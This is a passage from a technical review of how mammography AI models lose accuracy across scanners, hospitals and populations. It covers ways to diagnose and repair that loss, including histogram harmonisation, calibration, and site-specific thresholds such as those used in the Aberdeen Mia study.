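The two studies used different AI products, and St. Gallen's two scanner models were the MicroDose L50 and the Senographe Pristina. The choice of AI product or of scanners could have reversed the direction of the result.

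A correction that works in one programme could therefore do harm in another. Lowering the threshold for Philips, for example, would have caused more false alarms in Sweden, where the images already scored too high. A test result applies to one version of an AI product on one scanner model with one version of the scanner's software. If a hospital changes any of the three, it has to test again, starting with the scores of its healthy women.

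## Testing at a new hospital and finding the cause of a loss

When a model moves to a new hospital, the women, the radiologists, the image processing and the rule for counting cancers usually change along with the scanner. An external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a hospital that supplied none of its development data, can therefore show that the model does worse without showing why.

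### How much models have lost

In 2020 Xiaoqin Wang and colleagues at the University of Kentucky tested six models trained on DDSM, the American collection of scanned film mammograms. According to HealthExec's *Inconsistent AI*, three came from earlier publications and had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95 on DDSM images. The researchers built the other three, which had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.79. On three other datasets, all six had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.65, lower than any of the DDSM results.

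A model that passes one external validation may not pass the next. The DREAM Mammography Challenge, an open competition, produced an ensemble that combines the scores of 11 leading models. The ensemble's AUC was 0.90 at Kaiser Permanente Washington, which supplied the training data, and 0.92 on external data from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) then tested it on 37,317 examinations from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Both earlier populations were mostly White, while about 40% of the UCLA examinations came from women of other ethnic groups. The researchers oversampled cancers and weighted the results to represent the full set of 121,753 examinations.

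At UCLA, the ensemble's AUC was 0.85. At the radiologists' specificity of 93.0%, it found 54.7% of the cancers, while the radiologists found 82.6%. Adding the radiologist's opinion to the ensemble raised its sensitivity to 81.3%, no better than the radiologist alone.

The women examined are a likelier source of the loss at UCLA than the scanners or the proportion of cancers that were invasive. UCLA used only Hologic machines, and the two earlier cohorts used similar equipment. Invasive cancers made up 79% of cancers at UCLA, between the 73% in Washington and the 87% in Sweden. Among women who had already had breast cancer, the ensemble with the radiologist's opinion had a sensitivity of 59.6% and a specificity of 80.3%, against 85.0% and 94.5% for the radiologist alone. Hsu and colleagues point out that surgical scars can look like cancer and that public training data usually leave these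 women out. But these women accounted for only about 6% of examinations, so they probably explain just part of the loss.

Velarde, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography*, tested four publicly available models. End2End came from Mount Sinai, and GLAM, GMIC and DMV came from New York University (NYU). DMV processes all four images of an examination together, while the others process one at a time. The table compares the models' AUCs in this study with those their developers published.

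| Test data | End2End | GLAM | GMIC | DMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| INbreast | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CMMD | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The results suggest that unfamiliar kinds of image caused much of the loss. The NYU models were trained on digital images and performed close to chance on the scanned film of CBIS-DDSM. End2End was trained on scanned film, according to *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context*, and did best on CBIS-DDSM and worst on the digital images of CMMD. If one dataset were simply harder, every model would do badly on it. However, End2End may have trained on some of the CBIS-DDSM test images, and only four cancers in that dataset had the four views that DMV needs.

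DMV generalised best, so Velarde and colleagues also ran it on 11,440 examinations from the British OPTIMAM database. Its AUC was 0.84, not far below the 0.88 at NYU. But at a specificity of 93%, it found 54% of the cancers that doctors confirmed within three months, while the first radiologist found 88%.

The largest recent losses appear in Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. They trained five networks on CBIS-DDSM, three times each. One was ResNet-50, a standard network first trained on everyday photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn general features from very large image collections before a developer adapts them to a task. Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM had learned from mammograms, Rad-DINO from chest X-rays and DINOv2 from photographs. Rad-DINO reached an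 AUC of only 0.70 on CBIS-DDSM, so they did not test it further. The table gives the AUCs of the remaining four networks.

| Network | CBIS-DDSM (US, film) | CMMD (China, digital) | DMID (India, mixed) | MIAS (UK, film) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.630 |
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.847 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.669 |
| Mammo-FM | 0.846 | 0.561 | 0.612 | 0.681 |
| DINOv2 | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
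| Images with cancer | 40% | 70% | 23% | 16% |

Every network lost between 0.165 and 0.320. With the threshold set for 95% specificity, ResNet-50 found 46.5% of the cancers on CBIS-DDSM and 11% to 14% elsewhere, while random guessing would find 5%. The researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the same 714 CBIS-DDSM images they used for the reported results. This slightly inflates the starting figures, but not enough to explain losses this large.

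All four networks lost the least performance on MIAS, the only external collection that also consists of scanned film. This is consistent with the kind of image mattering, but MIAS has only 322 images, and its women and labels also differ from those in the other collections. Gabbualoy and colleagues state that their design cannot separate the effects of the detector, the frequency of cancer, the source of the labels and the population, because all four change together.

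Commercial systems have often done much better than academic models at hospitals outside their development data. In the five British services that Kelly and colleagues studied, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% over 39 months, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, against the reader's 95.2%. The academic models' losses therefore do not predict how a current commercial product will do, although Google's system needed a new threshold when the researchers ran it live.

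### A raw gap can mislead

The difference between two AUCs measures a loss only if the two test sets are equally hard. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, ran 15 foundation models on 15 public datasets. They kept each model fixed and trained only a final layer to predict cancer, using the Australian part of the RSNA challenge data. The best model had an average AUC of 0.718 on the external datasets.

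Averaged over the 15 models, the AUC for cancer was 0.017 higher on the external datasets than on the Australian test images, whereas the AUC for density was 0.092 lower. The cancer AUC was higher because each dataset defined cancer differently and some definitions made the task easier, not because the models had improved. VinDr-Mammo, for example, has no biopsy results, so BI-RADS category 5 counted as positive and categories 1 and 2 as negative, which excluded the uncertain cases in between. The Australian test set also had only 44 cancers, so its cancer AUC was imprecise.

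Radiologists' results on the same women help show how hard a test set is. If the radiologists' sensitivity falls at the second hospital by as much as the model's does, harder cancers are a more plausible cause than a software problem. The comparison has to count interval cancers as well as those found at screening.

### A check that needs no diagnoses

A tester can start looking for the cause before anyone knows which women have cancer. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that distinguishes a change in the mix of labels from a change in the images:

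1. Compare the classifier's outputs on reference examinations with its outputs on new ones. Make the same comparison for image features from a general-purpose network that learned without labels.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, estimate from the outputs how common each label is in the new data, and resample the reference examinations to match.
3. Repeat the comparisons. If the image features now agree, only the mix of labels had changed. If they still differ, the images have changed. If the outputs also differed before the resampling and agree after it, both have changed.

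The researchers tested this on EMBED with a density classifier and 1,000 reference examinations. With 250 new examinations, the method correctly identified a change of scanner more than 80% of the time. Checking the classifier's outputs alone detected only about a quarter of the scanner changes, so AI scores can stay stable even when the images have changed.

The method is less informative about labels for a cancer classifier, because 250 screening examinations contain only one or two cancers. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population, since both change the images. A change in the images does not necessarily make the classifier worse.

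### Splitting a loss into parts

When the diagnoses are known, the tester can calculate how much of a loss in performance comes from the mix of women. Suppose a model finds 79% of cancers at one hospital and 66% of the 200 cancers at a second, where women have denser breasts.

| | Share of cancers, first hospital | Sensitivity, first hospital | Share of cancers, second hospital | Sensitivity, second hospital |
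|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dense breasts | 60% | 85% | 30% | 77% (46 of 60) |
| Dense breasts | 40% | 70% | 70% | 61% (86 of 140) |
| All | 100% | 79% | 100% | 66% (132 of 200) |

If the model worked as well in each density group as it did at the first hospital, its sensitivity at the second would be 0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 70%, or 74.5%. The second hospital's higher share of dense breasts therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the 13-point loss. The other 8.5 points come from the scanner or something else.

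In general, if *p* and *q* are a group's shares of the cancers at the first and second hospital, and *s* and *t* are the sensitivities there, then

loss = Σ (*p* − *q*) · *s* + Σ *q* · (*s* − *t*),

where the sums run over the groups. The first sum is the part due to the mix and the second is the part that remains within the groups.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Both hospitals grade density in the same way.
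- Within each density group, the cancers are equally hard to see at both hospitals.
- Both hospitals count cancers by the same rule and follow women for the same time.
- The model flags about the same share of healthy women at both.

Chance may also explain part of the gap between predicted and observed sensitivity. With 200 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 66% runs from about 59% to 73%, which excludes the predicted 74.5%. With 100 cancers, it would run from about 57% to 75%, which includes the prediction, so the mix alone might explain the whole loss. The prediction is also uncertain, because it relies on sensitivities estimated at the first hospital.

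Comparing the loss across density groups helps narrow down its cause. Here the model lost about eight points in both non-dense and dense breasts, which could happen if a scanner lowered every score. If it had instead found 51 of the 60 cancers in non-dense breasts and 81 of the 140 in dense ones, the total would still be 132, but all of the remaining loss would be in dense breasts. The tester would then check whether the second hospital's dense group contains more breasts of the densest grade.

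Suppose next that the model flagged 7% of healthy women at the first hospital but only 4% at the second. The tester lowers the threshold at the second hospital until the model flags 7% there too, and sensitivity rises to 72%. Six of the 8.5 points lost were therefore due to lower scores, which a new threshold can correct. With 200 cancers, the remaining 2.5 points are too few to distinguish from chance. Density may also affect healthy women's scores, so it is safer to match the share flagged within each density group.

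The same applies to age. Two density groups and three age bands make six groups with about 33 cancers in each. At that size, a sensitivity of 66% is uncertain by 16 points either way. The groups are still useful for predicting overall sensitivity, but a tester should not draw strong conclusions from any one of them.

### Cancer types, labels and cues left by the site

The same formula applies to types of cancer. In the OPTIMAM data, DMV was better at finding in situ cancers (those that have not spread beyond the milk ducts or glands where they began) than invasive ones, while the radiologists did about equally well on both. A radiologist also examined 45 of the cancers that DMV gave its lowest scores. Asymmetries, where one breast has tissue that the other lacks, made up 11% of these missed cancers but 0.6% of the detected ones. Masses made up 24% of the missed cancers and 54% of the detected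 ones. The same software on the same scanner would therefore have lower sensitivity at a hospital where more of the cancers appear as asymmetries.

Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how the disease itself appears, which is easily mistaken for a scanner effect. In *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography*, one dataset had the youngest women, and 15% of its masses were smaller than 5 mm. The researchers could not tell whether the women's age or the size of the masses caused the gap in performance.

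The tester should also check whether both hospitals counted cancers by the same rule. When Velarde and colleagues added the cancers found at the next screen, three years later, DMV's sensitivity fell from 54% to 42% and the first radiologist's from 88% to 64%, on the same images. If the two hospitals followed women for different periods, the tester should recalculate both results using the shorter period.

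Labels that depend on judgement can exaggerate a loss in performance. Moffett and colleagues tested their models on two tasks, classifying the edge of a mass and predicting whether the mass is malignant. The AUC for edge type fell from between 0.92 and 0.95 at Duke to between 0.63 and 0.68 at Emory. The AUC for malignancy, which is determined by biopsy, fell by an average of 0.12 at the external sites. Part of the larger drop may be because radiologists at Duke and Emory label edges differently.

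A model can also perform worse at a second hospital because a cue that helped it at the first is missing there. To check for this, the tester compares the model's sensitivity at the first hospital for cancers with and without the cue. Suppose sensitivity is 88% for cancers with a skin marker and 65% for those without, and the second hospital uses no markers. If the missing markers explain the loss, sensitivity at the second hospital should be about 65%, so an observed value of 66% would fit. Cancers with markers may differ in other ways, so the tester should also erase the markers and check whether the scores change.

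These explanations overlap, because the women with denser breasts may also be the younger ones on the newer scanner. The losses that each factor explains separately can therefore add up to more than the total loss. A tester who wants a single breakdown of the loss should account for the factors in an order chosen beforehand, and report that order.

### Separating the scanner from the hospital

Whether a test can separate the scanner's effect from the hospital's depends on which machines each hospital has, not on how many women are tested. The table shows the possibilities for two scanner types, X and Y.

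| First hospital | Second hospital | What the test can separate |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Nothing, because scanner and hospital change together |
| X | X | The effect of the hospital, with the scanner type held constant |
| X and Y | Y | Both effects, if the scanner matters equally at both hospitals |
| X and Y | X and Y | Both effects, and whether the scanner matters more at one hospital |

Suppose the AUC at the first hospital is 0.92 on scanner X and 0.88 on scanner Y, and at the second hospital it is 0.85 on Y. The scanner effect within the first hospital is 0.04, and the hospital effect on Y is 0.03. Together they make up the whole drop from 0.92 to 0.85. If the second hospital also had X, and the AUC there was 0.91, the scanner effect at that hospital would be 0.06, which the tester could not find out without X there.

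Comparing machines within a hospital works only if similar women are examined on each. One machine may be in a mobile unit and another in a clinic for women with symptoms, so the tester should compare the two groups of women by age, breast density and reason for the examination. If a hospital replaces X with Y, the tester can also compare results before and after, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

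Many large studies have only part of this structure. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, each site used one scanner at a time, and the Swedish VAI-B data have Philips images from only one region.

Testing at four sites gives only three differences from the first site, which limits how well a study can identify the cause of a loss. The four-country benchmark had three differences for each network and at least four candidate causes, so many different explanations fit the results equally well. The British and American mammograms in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) give a single difference, and the researchers list the factors behind it as unknown.

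Testing at several sites can show whether a loss recurs and how much it varies between hospitals. It can also link the loss to a scanner type, if that type does worse at several hospitals that also have another type. No multi-site comparison can separate the effect of a hospital from the effect of something only that hospital has, such as a unique scanner model or image processing adjusted for its own radiologists. To separate them, someone has to change the setting on purpose or process the same raw images both ways.

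### Simulating another scanner

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses counterfactual images as another way to change the scanner while the women stay the same. Stammel and colleagues train a generative model on mammograms and their scanner types. To edit a mammogram, the model first summarises it in a set of numbers that, with the scanner type, are enough to rebuild it. It then swaps the scanner type and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The anatomy should stay largely the same while the look of the image changes. The original label still applies, so the tester can run the classifier on the edited images and measure the predicted loss.

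The mammography experiment used classifiers that grade breast density, not ones that detect cancer. The researchers trained three network designs, three times each, only on images from Hologic's Selenia Dimensions. For three other scanners in EMBED, they compared the predicted change in AUC with the real change, measured on real images chosen to have the same mix of density grades. Of the 27 predictions, 26 (96%) were in the right direction, and the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.69.

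For comparison, the researchers altered the original test images in five ordinary ways: gamma (which brightens or darkens the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The table shows each approach's average error in predicting the change in AUC.

| Approach | Senograph 2000D | Lorad Selenia | Clearview CSm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary perturbations | 0.033–0.040 | 0.004–0.006 | 0.013–0.019 |
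| Counterfactual images | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Because the perturbations predicted almost no change, their errors are roughly the size of the real losses. The counterfactual images predicted the loss on the Clearview almost exactly, but missed most of the largest loss, which was on the Senograph. On the Lorad Selenia, where there was hardly any loss, the counterfactual images did slightly worse than the perturbations. The correlation is also based on only three scanners, and the 27 results are not independent, so the researchers give no p-values for it. Most of the real changes are losses, so predicting the direction correctly is a modest achievement.

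The chest X-ray results were stronger. The correlation for changes of scanner was 0.93, against 0.30 for the best perturbation. The classifiers did better on one scanner than on the images they had trained on, and the counterfactual images predicted that improvement too.

The generative model needs images from the target scanner, but not their diagnoses. A hospital about to buy a scanner could use images from another hospital that already has one, without waiting years for interval cancers to appear. The model cannot simulate a scanner that has not yet produced any images.

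Borrowed images again make it hard to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital. If all the images from one scanner come from a hospital where women have denser breasts, the generative model may learn that this scanner makes breasts look denser. A classifier would then perform worse on the edited images partly because the editing had made the breasts look denser.

For cancer detection, the edit also has to preserve the tumour, because small errors in rebuilding an image can erase a faint mass or a speck of calcium. A tester can measure this by rebuilding images of known cancers without changing the scanner type. If the AI's scores fall, the rebuilding has damaged the signs of cancer, and the method would show a loss that the new scanner does not cause.

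## Making a model hold up across scanners, and checking that it does

The right fix for a model that does worse on some scanners depends on why it does worse, and each fix needs different data from the new scanner.

| What the tests found | Repair to try | Needed from the new scanner | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC unchanged, scores higher or lower | Realign the scores or reset the threshold | A few hundred examinations, no diagnoses | A worse ranking |
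| AUC lower, images differ in brightness or contrast | Image harmonisation | Images, often without diagnoses | Differences in sharpness and noise |
| The future scanner is unknown | More vendors in the training data, or augmentation | Nothing | A scanner unlike any in training |
| AUC lower because the women or their cancers differ | Retraining on local images | Images with confirmed diagnoses | A shortage of local cancers |

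Image harmonisation changes mammograms so that those from different scanners look more alike. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations.

Realigning scores is the easiest repair. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a cancer classifier's threshold on Hologic images so that sensitivity equalled specificity. On images from IMS Giotto, Siemens and GE machines, the AUC held up but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. They then replaced each new score with the Hologic score at the same rank, so a score higher than 90% of IMS scores became the score higher than 90% of Hologic scores. On IMS images, this raised the Youden index, which combines sensitivity and specificity, from 0.295 to 0.651. The method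 needed as few as 250 examinations and no diagnoses, but it assumes that cancer is about equally common among the patients examined on each scanner.

Retraining can adapt a model to different women and cancers as well as different scanners. *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* describes four public cancer models retrained on Australian images from six vendors' scanners. The AUC of one model, GMIC, rose from 0.824 to 0.883. The scanners, women and labels all differed from those in the original training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the scanners. Retraining also needs images of many cancers, which are rare in screening data.

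More varied training data help when the future scanner is unknown. Hickman and colleagues' three-vendor density network did best overall, but adding cases of only one class from another dataset can do harm. Augmentation imitates that variety. In *Domain Generalization for Mammographic Image Analysis with Contrastive Learning* (2023), a generative model redraws each mammogram in the styles of other vendors, and the network learns to produce similar features for every version of the same breast. Training on three vendors and testing on six showed gains in both mass detection and density grading. *Domain Generalization for Mammography Detection via Multi-style and Multi-view Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports better lesion detection on four vendors and one unseen public dataset. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* reports that a training procedure using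 no images from the new sites outperformed retraining approaches on four of five unseen datasets.

### Foreground-only histogram matching

A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value. Histogram matching changes an image's values until its histogram resembles that of a reference. *LUMINA* uses a version that counts only the breast:

1. Reverse any inverted files, so that dense tissue is bright in every image, and erase printed text.
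2. Find the breast. The background is exactly 0, so every pixel above 0 counts as breast.
3. For each value *p* in the source image, calculate *C*ₛ(*p*), the share of breast pixels at or below *p*. Calculate *C*ᵣ(*q*) in the same way for each value *q* in the reference.
4. Map each *p* to the *q* for which |*C*ₛ(*p*) − *C*ᵣ(*q*)| is smallest.
5. Replace the values of the breast pixels and leave the background at 0.

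If half of the source's breast pixels are at or below 1,800 and half of the reference's are at or below 1,200, then 1,800 becomes 1,200.

Matching the brightness distribution of the whole image goes wrong because the black background takes up a different share of each mammogram. Suppose the breast fills a quarter of the source image and half of the reference. The source is then 75% black, while in the reference, 75% of pixels are no brighter than the median of the breast. Matching therefore turns the source's background mid-grey and squeezes its whole breast into the brighter half of the reference breast's range, so a fatty breast may look dense. If the proportions are reversed, the darker half of the source breast turns black. In both cases, the result depends on breast size, which is not a property of the scanner.

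Lu and colleagues use a learned tone curve instead. For each image, a small network picks several coefficients *α* between −1 and 1. The method scales brightness to run from 0 to 1 and repeatedly applies

new value = old value + *α* · old value · (1 − old value).

With *α* = 0.8, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.40, while 0 and 1 stay the same. The curve applies to the whole image, so it cannot redraw local detail. On GE Senograph images, it raised the density classifier's AUC from 0.80 with the display window alone to 0.89. Unlike histogram matching, this method learns from labelled images, in this case 800 with known density grades from each new scanner.

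### The LUMINA, BreastMammo and DenseMammo benchmarks

Two papers from 2026 tested foreground-only matching on new public datasets. The image counts for LUMINA show how unevenly its vendors are represented.

| Dataset | Images | Women | Scanner vendors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMINA | 1,824 | 468 | IMS 1,326; Metaltronica 354; Fujifilm 116; Siemens 16; GE 8; Carestream 4 | Biopsy result, BI-RADS category, density |
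| BreastMammo | 894 | 447 | Not named | Biopsy result, BI-RADS category, density |
| DenseMammo | 2,480 | 620 | Not named | Density |

LUMINA, from a hospital in Istanbul, sorts vendors into high-energy (IMS and GE) and low-energy groups and matches every image to a low-energy reference. The best networks had an AUC of 0.935 for separating malignant from benign cases, 0.93 for separating low from high BI-RADS categories and 0.894 for density. Harmonisation improved all three tasks, and low-energy images, the minority, gained most. The paper presents these gains only in charts. The cancer task had 172 malignant breasts, and the best AUC varied between test groups with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a small gain would be hard to tell from chance.

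The LUMINA study did not keep any vendor's images out of training to use as a test. It used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into five groups and tests on each in turn after training on the others. Each model tested on IMS images had therefore trained on hundreds of other IMS images. Only Carestream was certain to be new to the model, because its four images came from a single patient, and four images are too few to test a model on a new vendor. The results support harmonisation for a hospital with a known mix of scanners, but they do not show that it prepares a model for a new scanner.

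Pan and colleagues, whose team also made LUMINA, turned the method into a form of augmentation for BreastMammo and DenseMammo. They match each training case to a randomly chosen image from the other dataset, using the same reference for the CC and MLO views, and blend the result with the original:

new image = *α* · matched image + (1 − *α*) · original image.

They make four copies of each case, with *α* at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the network trains on a range of styles instead of one standard style.

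The researchers trained a density classifier on both datasets and tested it on two others, LUMINA and a Vietnamese collection of 676 examinations described in *TN-Mammo* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026).

| Test data | AUC without matching | AUC with matching |
|---|---|---|
| TN-Mammo | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| LUMINA | 0.817 | 0.861 |

Two other augmentation methods gave smaller or inconsistent gains. MixStyle blends statistics inside the network, and the Fourier method swaps the broad brightness patterns of two images. Pan and colleagues argue that the Fourier method does badly because it includes the black background, and that its distortions remain in the breast even after the background is reset to black.

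The same type of network had density AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98 in tests within BreastMammo and DenseMammo, so matching recovered only about a fifth to a third of the drop on outside data. The two hospitals were new to the model, but the scanners may not have been. The paper does not name the scanner vendors in the training data, and TN-Mammo's description does not name its vendors either. The outside test covered only density, because that is the only label the two training datasets share.

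### Keeping probabilities trustworthy on other scanners

A model can rank women well and still give misleading probabilities. Probability calibration asks whether the model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight tasks, one of which is grading breast density. For that task, the researchers trained on 169,758 ordinary 2D images from Hologic's Selenia Dimensions. They then tested on 44,627 images from five other scanner models and on 108,369 synthetic 2D images from the Selenia Dimensions, which Hologic calls C-View.

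The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities. If the raw outputs for the four density grades are 4, 2, 0 and 0, the top grade has a probability of 85% without scaling. With *T* = 2, its probability falls to 61%, but it is still the top grade. The correction can therefore reduce a model's overconfidence without making it more accurate.

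The methods that worked best across the eight tasks depended on how the developer built the model:

- For a single network, the best choice was temperature scaling with some unrelated pictures added to the calibration images. The researchers used photographs of textures, about one for every ten calibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. A more elaborate method designed for changed data did no better.
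- Without any later correction, networks did best if training discouraged confidence in two ways at once. Label smoothing replaces a certain label with one slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions.
- For an average of several networks, the best choice was to correct each network before averaging, without the unrelated pictures. On the mammograms, adding the pictures often made the averaged probabilities worse.
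- Networks adapted from foundation models gave more trustworthy probabilities than networks trained from scratch, whatever the correction.

Better calibration on new data often meant worse calibration on the original data. For single networks, this trade-off was clearest in five of the eight tasks, not including density. It did appear for density when the researchers averaged networks trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation.

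The density results are averages over the six test sets, so they do not show which scanner or image type caused the most trouble. They are also weak evidence about cancer detection, because cancer is much rarer than any density grade. If 0.6% of women have cancer, a model that gives every woman a 0.6% chance has a calibration error of zero but detects no cancers.

### How harmonisation can do harm

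Matching each image separately can even out real differences in density. If 30% of the reference's breast pixels are brighter than 2,000, then about 30% will be in every matched image, whether the breast is fatty or extremely dense. Density grades depend largely on how much of the breast is bright, so matching removes much of that information. Software that measures density by counting bright pixels would give about the same result for every breast. A network can still use the pattern of the tissue, which may be why density grading in LUMINA improved anyway.

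A developer can avoid this by pooling the breast pixels of many women on each scanner and using one mapping for all images from that scanner, which preserves the differences between women. But if the women imaged on one scanner have denser breasts, the mapping removes that difference too, as separate density percentiles for each vendor do. The two pools should therefore have a similar mix of ages and densities.

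A learned method can make the same error. On images from Clearview scanners, Lu and colleagues' tone curve brightened fatty breasts and darkened dense ones. Grading improved for densities B and C and got worse for A and D. The overall AUC was 0.90 before and after, so the problem didn't show up in it. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because their training images from the new scanners included only grades B and C. A larger network for choosing the curve did better on images like the training ones and worse on the full test set.

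Harmonisation can also weaken signs of disease. Histogram matching never reverses the order of two brightness values, but it can merge them. This can make a faint mass harder to see, since it may differ from the surrounding tissue by only a few shades. A speck of calcium is often the brightest part of a breast image. If the reference contains no calcium, matching gives the speck the brightness of dense tissue, so it may stand out less.

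Methods that redraw every pixel are riskier. Lu and colleagues warn that these methods can introduce hidden artefacts, create shortcuts or remove subtle signs of disease. Testers should measure the contrast between known cancers and surrounding tissue before and after any harmonisation, especially for small calcifications and faint masses.

### Checking the repaired model

The repaired model has to find cancers, but Lu and colleagues' tone curve, the outside test of BreastMammo and DenseMammo, and the 2025 calibration study showed gains only in density grading. Correcting brightness is especially likely to help with density grading because density is a broad pattern of light and dark. A cancer may be a few pixels wide, and detecting it may depend on sharpness and noise, which a brightness correction does not fix. Testing the repaired model therefore requires biopsy results and, if possible,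 interval cancers.

Developers should keep images from one scanner model out of the whole development process, including the choice of reference image, blend strength and stopping point, and use them only for testing. Testing on images from a new hospital is not enough if that hospital uses a scanner model already used in development. A developer could run a first test with LUMINA by training without the 354 Metaltronica images and then testing on them, but a sample that small would give an imprecise result.

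The tester also has to run the old and new models on the same examinations from the original scanner, because a change that helps on a new scanner can make the model miss cancers on the one most women use. To detect this, the tester can set both models to flag the same share of healthy women and list the cancers that only one of them finds.

The last check repeats the dataset-of-origin test on the harmonised images. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) describes a useful design for the liver. The researchers adjust image features in several ways and train a classifier to identify the scanner after each adjustment. They then compare the classifier's performance with the diagnostic model's performance on a scanner left out of training. For mammograms, the women imaged on each scanner should have similar ages and breast densities, or the classifier may detect differences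 between the women rather than between the scanners.

If the classifier still identifies the scanner easily, harmonisation has left differences that a model could use as a shortcut. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues' classifier identified the scanner almost perfectly after identical cropping and scaling. If the classifier's accuracy falls to chance, harmonisation has removed the differences it could detect, but may also have removed signs of cancer. That result is an improvement only if the model also finds at least as many cancers on the unseen scanner, at the same false alarm rate, as it did without harmonisation.

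## Setting the decision threshold at each site and monitoring it

A model that ranks women well on a new scanner still needs the right decision threshold for that scanner, and an update to the scanner or the AI can suddenly make that threshold wrong. Both problems arose in the Aberdeen study of Kheiron's product Mia, published in 2023, and were solved step by step.

### The Aberdeen study

The researchers ran Mia on 55,916 screening examinations performed in north-east Scotland from April 2016 to March 2019, all on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia had already performed about as well as human readers on machines from four vendors. Kheiron had calibrated it on other models, including an older Hologic one, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

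In a retrospective study, Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at Kheiron's threshold of 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the screening service recalled.

The researchers then gave Kheiron local data to set a new threshold. The data covered 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 whose normal results were confirmed by a clear screen three years later, and 8,000 whose normal results had not yet been confirmed. The researchers excluded these women from the final test, which left 45,444 examinations with 303 screen-detected cancers. The original threshold would have recalled 48.3% of these examinations.

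The first local threshold was 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each machine, they found that it had jumped on four of the five, each on a different date. Mia itself had not changed, but the image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, ran the old software throughout.

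| | Scanner software 1.7 | Scanner software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Final threshold for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The staggered upgrade dates make this strong evidence, because a change in the women or the season would have affected all the machines at once. Comparing each machine with itself also holds the hospital constant. The upgrade hardly changed the radiologists' results, so nobody would have noticed it from them.

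The threshold of 0.2938, a compromise between scores from the old and new software, was slightly too high for the old version and much too low for the new one. Kheiron therefore set a separate threshold for each version, and the researchers tested both on data from the women they had held back.

| | Original threshold | Two local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
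| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The local thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 cancers that the original threshold would have flagged. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. For 15 of those 47, reviewers could see no lesion on the screening mammogram even in hindsight, so some of these flags may have been luck.

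Mia's recall rate of 13.0% was still more than twice the human reader's. The British limit is 9% after two readers and a review of disagreements, so Mia could not decide on its own which women to recall. Even with the two thresholds, its recall rate ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the machines.

### Matching the threshold to the AI's task

The best threshold depends on what happens after the AI flags a woman. The GEMINI study later used a newer version of Mia in the same region, and the team tuned and validated its thresholds on retrospective local data before live use. The supplement to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compares several of these thresholds, called operating points, in two roles.

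In the first role, Mia replaces the second human reader only when it and the first reader both classify an examination as normal. In the second, Mia is an extra reader, and radiologists review again the examinations that it flagged but two human readers had cleared. Operating points with higher numbers have lower thresholds, so they flag more women. The table gives the change from routine screening.

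| Mia's role | Operating point | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces second reader on normal results | 2 | −0.9% | −14.8% |
| Replaces second reader on normal results | 3 | 0.0% | −12.2% |
| Replaces second reader on normal results | 4 | 0.0% | −5.2% |
| Extra reader | 1 | +9.4% | +9.3% |
| Extra reader | 2 | +10.4% | +11.3% |

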